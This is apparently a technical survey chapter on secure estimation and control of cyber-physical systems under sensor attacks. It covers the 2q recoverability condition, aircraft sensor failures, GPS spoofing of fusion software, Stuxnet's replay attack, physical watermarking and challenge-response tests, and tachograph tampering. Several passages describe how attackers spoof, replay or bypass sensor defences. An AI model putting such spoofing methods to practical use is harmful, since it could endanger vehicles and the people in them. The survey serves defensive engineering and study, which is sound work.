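Few machines carry five copies of the same sensor. Most combine sensors for different quantities, such as position and speed, and readings from different times. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the voting rule to such machines, assuming linear equations of motion and no noise. For any two different states, they count the sensors whose readings would differ at some point during the observation period. The machine can recover the true state despite q false sensors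 exactly when this count exceeds 2q for every pair of states.

The four-sensor example shows why. Suppose states A and B would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If the machine is in state A, an attacker can make q of those sensors give their state-B readings. If it is in state B, the attacker can make the other q give their state-A readings. The readings are the same in both cases.

Collecting readings over more time steps can increase the number of false sensors the system can tolerate, but only until the number of steps equals the number of state variables. The number of false sensors must always be less than half of the total.

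*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states the condition in a form engineers can test. After any 2q sensors are removed, the remaining sensors must still determine the state. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) still gives this as the standard condition. For detection, it is enough that the state remains recoverable after any q sensors are removed, as *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) notes.

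If a car's state consists of its position and speed, both can be determined from successive readings of a position sensor, but not from a speed sensor alone, because its readings don't show where the car started.

| Sensors | False sensors the car can always detect | False sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 position | 2 | 1 |
| 2 position, 1 speed | 1 | 0 |
| 3 position, 2 speed | 2 | 1 |

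The two speed sensors in the last row bring the total to five, but they don't increase the number of false sensors the car can tolerate. Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" linear systems can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors, which is just under half. But their result describes systems with randomly chosen numbers, in which every sensor responds to every part of the state, whereas real speed sensors don't respond to position.

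The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout the observation period. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. The assumption is less obviously realistic for an attacker who can move a laser from one sensor to another.

### The cost of finding the false sensors

The simplest way to find the false sensors is to try every possible set of them and check whether the remaining sensors agree. With 60 sensors, of which 20 may be false, there are about 4.2 quadrillion sets. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a system meets the 2q condition is hard in the same sense.

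The motion of a linear system is a combination of separate patterns, such as a swing or a decay. The state is easier to recover when at least 2q + 1 sensors respond to each pattern, because a computer can then do it in a reasonable time. This requirement is equivalent to the 2q condition when no two independent patterns share the same rate.

A common shortcut minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For five direct distance readings, this gives the middle value. But suppose two sensors correctly report 10 m, and a third, which reports in decimetres, gives 140 instead of 100. The total disagreement is 40 at 10 m but 4 + 4 = 8 at 14 m, so the shortcut picks 14 m. Converting the third reading to metres would fix this example. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) reports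 several cases in larger simulated systems where the shortcut gave a wrong state.

The paper's own method is exact when there is no noise. When a set of sensors is inconsistent, the program looks for a small conflicting group within it, which rules out every other set containing that group. In tests with up to 60 sensors, this reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 50, and a second technique raised that factor to 75. With noise, an attacker can hide a small false signal, but the error it causes is also limited.

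If the system meets the 2q condition and there is no noise, only the true state can agree with all but q of the sensors. An untrusted program can therefore search for the state, and a checker only has to count how many sensors agree with the state it finds. The check still assumes that no more than q sensors are wrong.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

An attacker who can also interfere with the machine itself has more options. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo prove in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) that an attack is undetectable exactly when the readings match those of some normal operation. Even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the equations of motion and unlimited computing power cannot detect such an attack, because it receives the same readings in both cases.

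One example is a model of a municipal water network with seven pressure sensors. An attacker takes water from a reservoir, adjusts a pump so that the pressure elsewhere stays normal, and falsifies the one sensor that measures the reservoir. The theft then doesn't show in any of the seven readings. In a simulated power grid, the only generator with sensors runs normally while the other two become unstable.

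Adding a secret test signal doesn't remove this limit. In a linear system, the response to the test signal and the effect of the attack add together, so the attacker doesn't need to know the signal.

One trustworthy sensor can make it possible to detect errors in the others. In a model of a power grid with 14 connection points, four false measurements can go undetected by a monitor that checks each moment separately. A monitor that also uses the equations of motion can detect any number of false measurements if one measurement of a generator's angle is known to be correct, because that measurement is enough to reconstruct the whole state over time.

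### The arithmetic of shared failures

The 2q condition makes no assumption about probability, but choosing q usually does. Suppose two channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ in an hour. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the probability is about

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶,

which is 100 times higher. Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly changes the result. Independent failures of all three would have a probability of 10⁻¹², but the shared cause still contributes 10⁻⁶.

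Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies on this kind of arithmetic. It builds one perception system from cameras and a separate one from radar and lidar, each meant to be able to guide the car alone. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) gave the reasoning in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by driving would take about 300 million hours without a failure, at 95% confidence, while showing 10⁻⁴ for each of two channels would take about 30,000 hours.

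The two failures may be partly dependent, as long as the probability that both occur is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities, for some modest number c. In the example with 1% shared failures, c is 100.

It is hard to show that c is small. The shared contribution falls to 10⁻⁸ only if at most 0.01% of failures are shared. Confirming that would take about 30,000 failures of one channel, with none of them shared, and at 10⁻⁴ failures an hour these would take 300 million hours to collect. Redundancy therefore provides no saving if engineers have to establish independence by driving.

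The argument that different kinds of sensor will share fewer failures therefore has to rest on their physical differences. Radar doesn't need daylight, and the metal surfaces that produce false radar echoes don't cause the same error in a camera. This is a good argument, but heavy snow can affect all three kinds of sensor, and a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from all of them.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested the general strategy in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* Their neural networks made correlated errors even with separate training data and different designs. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. The objects were simple three-dimensional digits, so the experiment casts doubt on the assumption but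 does not measure c for a real car.

Redundancy also works better against some errors than others. A car that brakes when either system reports an obstacle misses only the obstacles that both systems miss, but it also brakes for a false alarm from either one.

### Three aircraft accidents

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany Flight 888T crashed off the French coast near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. It was on a check flight before its return from a lease. The aircraft had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, which indicates how close it is to a stall.

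According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without following the procedure for protecting these sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at cruising altitude, so both stuck at nearly the same angle. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct. The crew then slowed down at low altitude to test the automatic stall protection, which did not act because it relied on the frozen sensors. A stall warning did sound, but the crew lost control during the recovery.

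With three sensors, two correct readings can outvote a false one, but here a single rinse had disabled two of the three sensors. The investigators also criticised the decision to improvise the test at low altitude.

Seven weeks earlier, on 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, suddenly pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send brief spikes of false data, including false angles of attack, while the other two worked normally.

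A simple vote would have rejected the spikes, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight computers used a more complicated rule. They normally averaged the angles from two units. If one of these differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current readings. When a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, they accepted it and commanded the nose down. The bureau knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The timing of the spikes was accidental, but an attacker who knew the rule could have timed them this way deliberately.

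The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators traced this to an incorrect calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

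The revised software compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two readings can't show which one is false, but that isn't necessary here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A machine that can't operate safely without the disputed measurement needs a third sensor or some other way to continue.

### Attacks on sensor fusion

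Automated vehicles usually use sensor fusion rather than voting, weighting each sensor by its expected accuracy at that moment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false reading then matters only if it dominates the combined estimate.

An attack called FusionRipper, published in 2020, showed how false satellite signals can make positioning software reject a correct lidar position. It targeted the software in Baidu's Apollo driving system, which combines satellite positions, lidar and inertial sensors. The attacker first sends satellite signals that shift the position slightly and watches how the car responds. Occasionally the software assigns low confidence to its lidar position, and the car begins to follow the false signal. When this happens, the attacker rapidly increases the shift. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the software rejects the correct lidar position as an outlier.

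In simulations based on recorded drives, attacks with the best settings pushed the car off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of attempts, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91%. These figures apply to the software of that time.

In 2026, Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on two sensors at once. An infrared laser aimed at the camera and false lidar echoes made both sensors appear to show the same object, which the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They did not test the attack on a real vehicle. Only a few of the 48 studies in their review had examined fusion.

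### Commands that are safe whichever sensor is wrong

A machine doesn't always have to identify the false sensor to act safely. If a car's four sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 10, 10, 14 and 14 m, the car can brake for an obstacle at 10 m and be safe in either case. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) works out which states remain plausible when the readings don't determine a single state.

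Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, extended the idea to noisy sensors and tested it on a drone. If at most s of p sensors are false, their program checks every group of p − s sensors and keeps the states consistent with every sensor in at least one group. It then looks for a command that is safe for all of these states, as a robust certificate requires. The drone had eight sensors, two for each horizontal position and velocity, so with one false sensor the program checks only eight groups. Under attack, the drone behaved safely only with the filter.

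The proof assumes that a safe command always exists, which Tan and colleagues call hard to verify in general. When the program found none, it commanded the drone to hover, which is possible for a drone inside a fenced area but not for a fixed-wing aircraft.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the 2q condition to a monitor that supervises an untrusted controller. The controller is a learned program that runs the base stations of a mobile phone network, and the monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the network approaches an unsafe state. Many of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker can easily own.

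The monitor needs only the quantities that determine whether the network is safe, so the condition is easier to meet than it would be for the full state. In Al-Eryani's example network, the monitor can tolerate one false channel if it has to recover the full state, two if safety depends on the condition of each cell, and three if safety depends only on the total load.

If too many channels are false, a monitor that picks one plausible state can miss a danger. Al-Eryani shows that the best monitor acts on all plausible states together, much like the drone's filter. This monitor doesn't miss a danger, but an attacker can trigger the fallback by making a dangerous state look plausible.

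Knowing which sensors an attacker cannot reach helps most. With three counters inside the base station that no phone can influence, the monitor can tolerate six false channels instead of two. Those counters are enough to determine the state, so every other channel could be false at once.

These numbers are fragile because they depend on applying an exact mathematical test to a model that engineers must fit to data. A model error of a fraction of a per cent changed the calculated number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three. Al-Eryani therefore recommends that anyone who publishes such a number also state the assumed safety margin.

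## Physical watermarking and challenge-response tests of sensors

Comparing sensors with one another, or with a model of the machine, cannot detect an attack that replays a good recording of earlier readings. Genuine readings recorded during normal operation agree with each other and with the model, whatever the machine is doing now. The Stuxnet malware, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, showed the plant's operators such a recording.

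*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the Stuxnet attack from its code. An early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of the centrifuge protection system, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and replayed them in a loop to the plant's own control program, and so to the control-room screens and software alarms. Meanwhile it closed the valves that let gas out of the centrifuges, which raised the pressure. The control program kept running, but its commands had no effect. A checker that got its readings from the same controllers would have accepted any command that was safe at the recorded pressure.

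Langner found the replay only in Stuxnet's attack on centrifuge pressure, though many accounts attribute it to the better-known attack on centrifuge speed. The speed attack suspended the control program, which left the last normal values in memory. An unchanging reading looked right because the speed is normally constant.

Replay attacks require no model of the plant, which is one reason they have received attention, according to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026). Replayed physical signals also get past the signatures and counters described earlier. The machine can detect them by doing something unpredictable and checking whether the readings respond.

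### A secret signal in the command

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking in 2009, and Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli developed it for industrial control systems in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014). The controller adds a small, secret random change, called a physical watermark, to each command.

Suppose a car's cruise control acts ten times a second. Let x be the amount by which the speed exceeds the set speed, and let u be the command. Then

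next x = a·x + b·u + w,

where a and b describe the car and w is random noise, such as gusts of wind, with standard deviation σ_w. The command is

u = g(y) + e,

where g(y) is the normal response to the reading y, and e is the watermark, with standard deviation σ_e. The detector predicts the next reading and calculates the residual, which is the part it did not predict:

r = next y − a·y − b·u.

If the sensor reports the true speed, the residual is just the noise w. Now suppose an attacker replays old readings. Those readings contain the effects of an old watermark e′ and old noise w′. The controller responds to each of them with the same g(y) as before, so that part cancels, and the residual is

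r = w′ + b(e′ − e).

Its variance is σ_w² + 2b²σ_e² instead of σ_w². Without a watermark the two variances are equal, and the residuals reveal nothing.

Many controllers also estimate the system's state from earlier readings, for example with a Kalman filter, and a mismatch between this estimate and the recording can expose a replay without any watermark. The mismatch usually fades too quickly to help. In a system with one state variable, each step multiplies it by (a + bL)(1 − K), where L is the controller's gain and K is the filter's. With a = 0.9, bL = −0.4 and K = 0.5, the factor is 0.25, and about a thousandth of the mismatch is left after five steps. Mo and Sinopoli showed that only systems in which the mismatch fades are vulnerable to replay.

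The detector can add up 20 squared residuals and divide the sum by σ_w². In normal operation, the result averages 20 and exceeds 37.6 in 1% of cases, so 37.6 can serve as the alarm threshold. The table shows the chance of detecting a replay at this false alarm rate for watermarks of different strengths.

| Watermark's effect relative to the noise (bσ_e/σ_w) | Increase in the variance of the car's speed | Detected from 1 reading | Detected from 20 readings |
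|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 14% | 90% |
| 2 | 400% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

If the noise changes the speed by about 0.05 m/s in each tenth of a second, a watermark of equal strength adds random accelerations of about 0.5 m/s², which passengers would feel. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) finds the same trade-off more generally. The control cost and a lower bound on how detectable a replay is both rise in proportion to the watermark's power.

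### A sensor that simulates the plant

Replaying a recording is a fairly crude way to fake sensor readings. An attacker who controls a sensor and knows the car's equations and control program can instead simulate the car with made-up noise and report the simulated readings. Without a watermark, no test can distinguish these readings from real ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore asked in *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) how much an attacker can distort a sensor's readings while knowing everything except the watermark's values.

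Their detector runs two tests on the long-run averages of squared residuals:

1. The average of (next y − a·y − b·g(y) − b·e)² must equal σ_w².
2. The average of (next y − a·y − b·g(y))² must equal σ_w² + b²σ_e².

The first test subtracts the watermark's effect and checks that only noise is left. The second checks for the watermark without subtracting its effect. Suppose b = 1, the noise has variance 4, and the watermark has variance 1.

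| Sensor | Test 1 (should be 4) | Test 2 (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 5 |
| Simulates the car with noise of variance 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Simulates the car with noise of variance 3 | 4 | 3 |

The third sensor passes the first test because its fabricated noise is slightly too small, but this worsens its result in the second test.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both tests, the distortion it adds to the noise has an average square of zero in the long run. If the system is also stable, with a between −1 and 1, the average squared difference between the reported and true values is zero too. This holds even when the sensor measures the true value and uses it to estimate the watermark, because it can't separate the watermark from the noise.

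The theorem assumes a linear system with known parameters. Its basic form also assumes Gaussian noise. For other noise, the watermark's effect must have the same distribution as the noise, which increases the total random disturbance by a factor of √2. With several inputs and directly measured states, the machine also needs as many independent inputs as state variables. A car whose state is its position and speed, and whose only input is acceleration, does not meet this condition.

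The stability condition excludes distance, the quantity that matters most in the braking check. A position is the sum of past movements, so a = 1 and an error in it never fades. If a sensor adds 10 m to its distance readings once and then reports every later movement correctly, the distortion is zero at every later step. Its long-run average is then also zero, but the distance stays wrong by 10 m. A normal car that started 10 m further back would produce the same readings, so this is one of the undetectable attacks that Pasqualetti and colleagues describe.

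A test over a short period would probably detect a sudden 10 m jump, but not a slow drift. If the noise in each step is 0.1 m and the sensor adds 0.01 m to the distance at each step, the squared residuals rise by only 1%, and detecting that rise takes hours at ten readings a second. An additional test of the average residual would need about 90 seconds for the shift to reach three standard deviations of that average, and by then the error is 9 m.

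In practice, tests have to work over finite periods. Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that a sensor may report true measurements for a long time and then false ones in short bursts, which a long average would hide. They recommend testing a moving window of recent readings. In their simulation, the sensor began reporting false measurements at step 4,500, and the test statistic rose steadily from about then.

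Both tests depend on keeping the watermark secret. An attacker who can read the complete command u can simulate the car's response to it and pass them. Stuxnet's code sat between the control program and the valves, so it would have received any watermark the program added. A device close to the actuator and beyond the attacker's reach has to add the watermark instead.

### Adaptive watermarks and camera images

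A continuous watermark constantly disturbs the machine, even though attacks are rare. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) therefore limited how often the controller may add a watermark, and calculated when adding it would minimize the average delay in detecting an attack.

Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, trained a program to adjust the watermark's strength continuously, keeping it weak in normal operation and strengthening it when an attack seems likely. In simulations of a Siemens machine-tool controller, it raised an alarm after about one reading on average. A version trained only to save energy used a thirteenth as much watermark energy but took about 34 readings to raise the alarm. A version trained only to detect attacks raised the alarm at once, but used about 130 times as much energy and disturbed the machine about 100 times as much.

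They also tested the method on a real stepper motor, replaying old position readings while reversing the motor's commands. The detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings. In simulations of the same motor, watermarks designed for a single linear model were either costly or too weak, because the motor behaves differently at different speeds.

No simple equation predicts the watermark's effect on a camera image. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this effect. The network compresses each image to 64 numbers and predicts how these change after a given command. The detector compares the prediction with the images that arrive.

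The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting a moving human arm. In 30 runs, the researchers replaced the live images with recorded ones. With the watermark, the detector recognised the replay in 29 runs, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it had raised a false alarm before the replay began. Without the watermark, it recognised none of the replays. The detector also raised an alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, so an operator would see many unnecessary stops.

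In a separate test of 30 attacked runs, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 runs when nothing stopped it and in none when an alarm triggered a controlled stop. The stop relied on trusted measurements of the robot's position and speed, so the method protects against false images but not against false readings from every sensor. Parameshwaran and colleagues give no formal safety guarantee.

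### Silence as a challenge

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors emit a signal and measure what comes back, so they can be tested without disturbing the machine's motion. The sensor stops emitting at a random moment, and any signal it still receives must come from something else.

This is the principle of PyCRA, a method from 2015. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) describe it in an extended version, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*. They applied it to a toothed-ring wheel-speed sensor with a coil that produces its own magnetic field. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a false signal at just one such sensor made the car skid off the road.

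A magnetic field takes time to fade after the coil switches off. In one example, the sensor's own signal took 35 milliseconds to disappear, while a faster attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds. The detector therefore uses a model to predict how the sensor's signal should fade, and checks for any signal the prediction doesn't explain.

Attackers can try to switch off their own signal when they notice that the sensor has gone silent, but their equipment takes time to do so. In more than 30 experiments, PyCRA accurately distinguished attacks from normal signals when it took 10,000 samples a second and the attacker needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to fall silent. At 30,000 samples a second, a delay of 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Shoukry and colleagues surveyed commercial coils strong enough for an attack and found that they take much longer than 200 microseconds to fall silent.

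PyCRA can sometimes recover the true wheel speed as well. An attack adds a second frequency to the signal, and only this false frequency persists during the silence. Identifying it usually required an attacker delay of 10 to 15 milliseconds.

The attacker also has to notice when the silence ends, which is difficult because PyCRA restarts its signal weakly at first, making it hard to distinguish from noise. An attacker who resumes too early is exposed. Even if this happens in only 0.1% of challenges, 1,000 challenges reveal the attack with a probability of at least 63%.

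In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) nevertheless bypassed PyCRA completely on a medical drop counter, using a low-cost microcontroller and a couple of crude electrical components. They point out that PyCRA's only secret is the timing of the emitter's changes, which an attacker can observe as soon as they happen. The sensor measures the incoming signal only when it takes a sample, which at 10,000 samples a second is every 100 microseconds. If the emitter goes silent just after one sample, an attacker who samples faster and reacts within 5 microseconds has 95 microseconds to spare before the next.

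The two results are compatible. Shoukry and colleagues are right that no attacker can react instantly, but the attacker only has to react before the next sample. Reacting that quickly is hard with a large coil and much easier with a light source, which can switch off far faster. Sampling more often helps the defender until the attacker has faster electronics. Shin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no effective defence was both robust and applicable to active sensors in general.

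Lidars with randomized pulse timing apply the same idea, since an echo at the wrong moment must be false. An attacker can get around this by flooding the receiver, as described earlier, or by relaying the lidar's own pulse with a delay. A delay of 67 nanoseconds makes an object appear 10 m further away. If the attacker can also mask the real echo, the overestimated distance makes a braking check more likely to pass.

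Passive sensors such as cameras, thermometers and satellite receivers emit no signal to switch off. A watermark in the machine's commands can still test a passive sensor if the commands affect what it measures, as with the camera watching the robot arm, but it can't test a sensor that measures the weather.

### Detection delay and time to collision

A test that detects every attack is still useless if the alarm comes after the crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 60 m away when an attacker starts to replay images of an empty road. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and needs 25 m to stop, so it must start braking within

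(60 − 25)/20 = 1.75 seconds.

If the alarm comes after 1.23 seconds, the median delay for the robot arm, the car stops about 10 m before the obstacle. If it comes after 2 seconds, the car has 20 m left and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s.

Collecting the 20 readings in the earlier example takes two seconds. With a watermark as strong as the noise, each completely false window of 20 readings has a 90% chance of triggering an alarm. The table shows how far away the obstacle must be when the replay starts for the car to stop in time, assuming the replay starts at the beginning of a window.

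| Windows completed | Chance that an alarm has sounded | Distance travelled | Obstacle must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40 m | 65 m away |
| 2 | 99% | 80 m | 105 m away |
| 3 | 99.9% | 120 m | 145 m away |

These figures are optimistic for a distance sensor. A change in speed of 0.05 m/s shifts the car's position by only 5 mm in a tenth of a second, which is hard to detect in a distance reading that may be off by 2 m. The watermark's effect on the distance builds up over time, but the car keeps moving in the meantime.

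Challenge-response tests are much faster because they don't wait for the machine to respond. If a sensor issues a challenge at least every 100 milliseconds and needs 1 millisecond to evaluate it, the car travels about 2 m before the first result. This adds little to the braking distance, provided the attacker can't stop transmitting quickly enough to pass the test.

The response to an alarm must not depend on the suspect sensor. Full braking meets this requirement because it needs no distance reading, but steering around the obstacle does not because it needs one.

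### What a passed test allows a checker to assume

A window of 20 readings can pass the watermark test even if its newest readings are false, because a replay that began three readings ago has hardly changed the total. A pass is the strongest evidence for the oldest reading. That reading is false only if the replay had already begun when it was taken, in which case all 20 readings would be false and the test would have detected the replay with 90% probability.

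A cautious checker can therefore start from the oldest reading in the last window that passed and assume the worst case since then. Suppose that this reading was taken two seconds ago and gave a distance of 80 m, accurate to within 2 m. The car's speed is at most 21 m/s, so it has travelled at most 42 m since, and the obstacle is at least 80 − 2 − 42 = 36 m away. The car needs 27.6 m to stop from 21 m/s, so it may continue for now. If the old reading were 70 m, the obstacle could be only 26 m away, and the checker would have to refuse to let the car continue.

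This reasoning assumes that the watermark stayed secret, the model of the car is accurate, and the attacker used a replay rather than a slow drift. The 90% is the chance of detecting a particular attack if it happens, not the probability that the readings are true, which also depends on how often anyone attacks.

A sensor with a constant offset passes the watermark test, so the 2 m accuracy has to be established another way, such as by calibration. To rule out such an offset, the machine needs a reference of known position or a second sensor that the same attacker or fault cannot affect.

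When a sensor passes a challenge in which its emitter goes silent, a checker may assume that no foreign signal above the alarm threshold was present when the sensor sampled during the silence. The checker may extend this assumption to the readings just before the silence only if an attacker's equipment could not have switched off between samples. The challenge cannot rule out relayed pulses, because they stop when the emitter stops, as real echoes do.

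## Paired and sealed sensors in tachographs and electricity meters

Watermarks and challenge-response tests are still mostly research methods, but truck tachographs and electricity meters have used cryptography in everyday service for decades. Unusually, the person with the most to gain from a false reading in these devices is often the sensor's own user, who can tamper with it undisturbed for years.

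A tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's working hours, so that inspectors can check whether the driver has rested. In the late 1990s, about 50 people a year died in Britain in sleep-related accidents involving heavy vehicles, according to Ross Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998). But a driver under pressure to deliver a load may want some of the driving to go unrecorded.

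### Pairing the sensor with the recorder

New European trucks have carried digital tachographs since 2006. As the gearbox turns, a motion sensor, usually mounted on it, sends electrical pulses to a recording unit in the cab, which converts them into speed and distance. Anyone who can reach the cable between the sensor and the recording unit could remove pulses, so the two devices share a secret key that protects their messages.

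*Common Security Mechanisms*, an appendix to the EU's 2016 tachograph regulation, describes how an approved workshop sets up this key:

1. A mechanic inserts a workshop card into the recording unit. The card holds one part of a master key and the unit holds the other, so neither is enough alone.
2. The unit combines the two parts and derives an identification key from the result.
3. The sensor sends its serial number, and the unit encrypts it with the identification key and sends it back.
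4. The sensor compares this with an encrypted copy in its own memory. If they match, the unit must have the right key.
5. The sensor sends its pairing key, encrypted under the master key, and the unit decrypts it.
6. The unit generates a new session key and sends it to the sensor, encrypted with the pairing key.
7. The unit sends some pairing information in the same way. The sensor encrypts this information with the session key and returns it, which proves to the unit that the sensor is genuine.

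The international standard *Road vehicles — Tachograph systems — Part 3* describes a sensor that, in normal operation, sends a real-time speed signal and also communicates over an encrypted data link. The unit can retrieve the sensor's own pulse count over that link and compare it with the number of pulses it received.

Suppose the sensor produces 8 pulses per metre, so it counts 800,000 over 100 km. If a hidden switch in the cable drops 10% of them, the unit receives only 720,000, and comparing the two counts exposes the switch. But if someone feeds the sensor a false rotation that produces only 720,000 pulses, both counts are 720,000. The encrypted message is genuine, but the recorded distance is 10 km short.

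### What the sensor must do and what others must do

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists the security requirements for the motion sensor in its *Common Criteria Protection Profile Digital Tachograph* (2017). The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating security products. A motion sensor needs a security certification based on this profile before it can be sold for use in tachographs. The profile is still in use, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, last updated its guidance on applying it in December 2025 (*Digital Tachograph Motion Sensor PP Clarifications*, 2025).

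The profile names ten threats and divides the work of countering them between the sensor and its surroundings.

| Threat | Duties of the sensor | Duties of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, deleted or replayed messages | Authenticate the recording unit, protect the link, log attacks | Correct pairing by the workshop |
| Unauthorised use of functions | Control access | Removal of test access before sale |
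| Modified software | Accept only authorised updates | Secure manufacture, inspections |
| Modified hardware | Make tampering detectable | Secure manufacture, approved workshops, inspections, police checks |
| Heat, magnetism and other physical attacks | Resist or report them | Seals, inspections, police checks |
| False mechanical input | Supply authentic motion data | Seals, inspections, police checks |
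| Disturbed power supply | Keep working predictably | Inspections, police checks |
| Stolen keys | Protect stored keys | Secure key handling, approved workshops, safe disposal |
| Stolen design knowledge | Make tampering detectable | Secure development, manufacture and delivery |
| Leftover test modes | Work reliably | Removal of test modes before sale |

Cryptography protects well against the first threat but not against false mechanical input, because the sensor cannot detect whether its input comes from the gearbox. The profile requires the sensor to derive its data only from its mechanical input, and a sensor moved from the gearbox to an imitation still meets that requirement. Only a broken seal or an alert inspector would reveal the move.

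Anderson reported that some fitters took bribes to install seals badly, and that some drivers broke seals and repaired them invisibly. Steam cleaning also destroyed seals, which gave dishonest drivers an excuse and made honest ones look suspicious. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018) brought tachograph seals up to a newer security standard. Even a perfect seal shows only that nobody has disturbed the sensor since the fitter sealed it, so its value still depends on the fitter's honesty.

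The workshop is also a weak point in the pairing. Mechanics need to be able to replace broken sensors, so a dishonest mechanic with a valid card can pair a sensor too. The session key then stays in use until the next workshop calibration, which may be two years away.

The profile also requires the sensor to keep working when authentication fails. After a set number of failed pairing attempts (at most 20), the sensor logs the event but continues to send plain speed pulses. This makes sense for a recorder, since an inspector can check the log later. A checker that controls an actuator would have to treat the same pulses as unauthenticated immediately.

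### From hidden switches to imitation gearboxes

Anderson wrote the 1998 study for the British government while the EU was planning to replace paper charts with smartcards. He used a survey of 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences, about 69% of which involved no tampering. In one common fraud, two drivers met halfway along a long route, swapped trucks and started new charts. Each driver could then show charts on which he appeared to have rested every other night. The sensors had worked correctly, but the records did not show who had been driving.

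Another 24% or so involved the tachograph's power supply or the signal from its sensor, and about 5% involved the recording instrument itself. Six convictions involved remote-controlled devices hidden in the wiring, which let the driver lower the recorded speed or set it to zero and then restore normal operation before an inspection.

Modernisation had already made some tampering easier. Older tachographs used a rotating cable that tended to break if anyone jammed it. After manufacturers replaced it with electrical pulses, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold.

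By 1998 there was general agreement that the sensor's signal needed cryptographic protection. Anderson warned that the proposals did not address attacks on the sensor's seal, and asked how anyone could load keys safely when some fitters worked for the attackers. He also expected criminals to modify the recording unit's software or build complete counterfeits. Protecting the signal does not help in either case, because such a unit can decrypt a correct message and then record something else.

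Anderson's textbook chapter *Monitoring and Metering* (2020) reports that when the EU required encryption between the sensor and the recording unit, sellers of illegal devices responded with a box that imitates a gearbox. The real sensor sits inside the box, measures whatever motion the box produces, and correctly encrypts the false result.

Magnets are a simpler way to attack the sensor. Many motion sensors detect rotation magnetically, so a strong outside field can make a moving truck appear parked. The Joint Research Centre's profile therefore gives manufacturers the choice of making the sensing element immune to magnetic fields or making the sensor detect interference so that the recording unit can store a fault. The second option creates evidence of the attack but doesn't recover the true speed.

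### What the conviction figures can show

Anderson reported that police intelligence suggested remote-controlled devices were more common than six convictions out of 1,060 would indicate, and blamed the low number on how hard the devices were to find. An officer might measure a truck speeding and then find a sealed, apparently well-calibrated tachograph that contradicted the radar.

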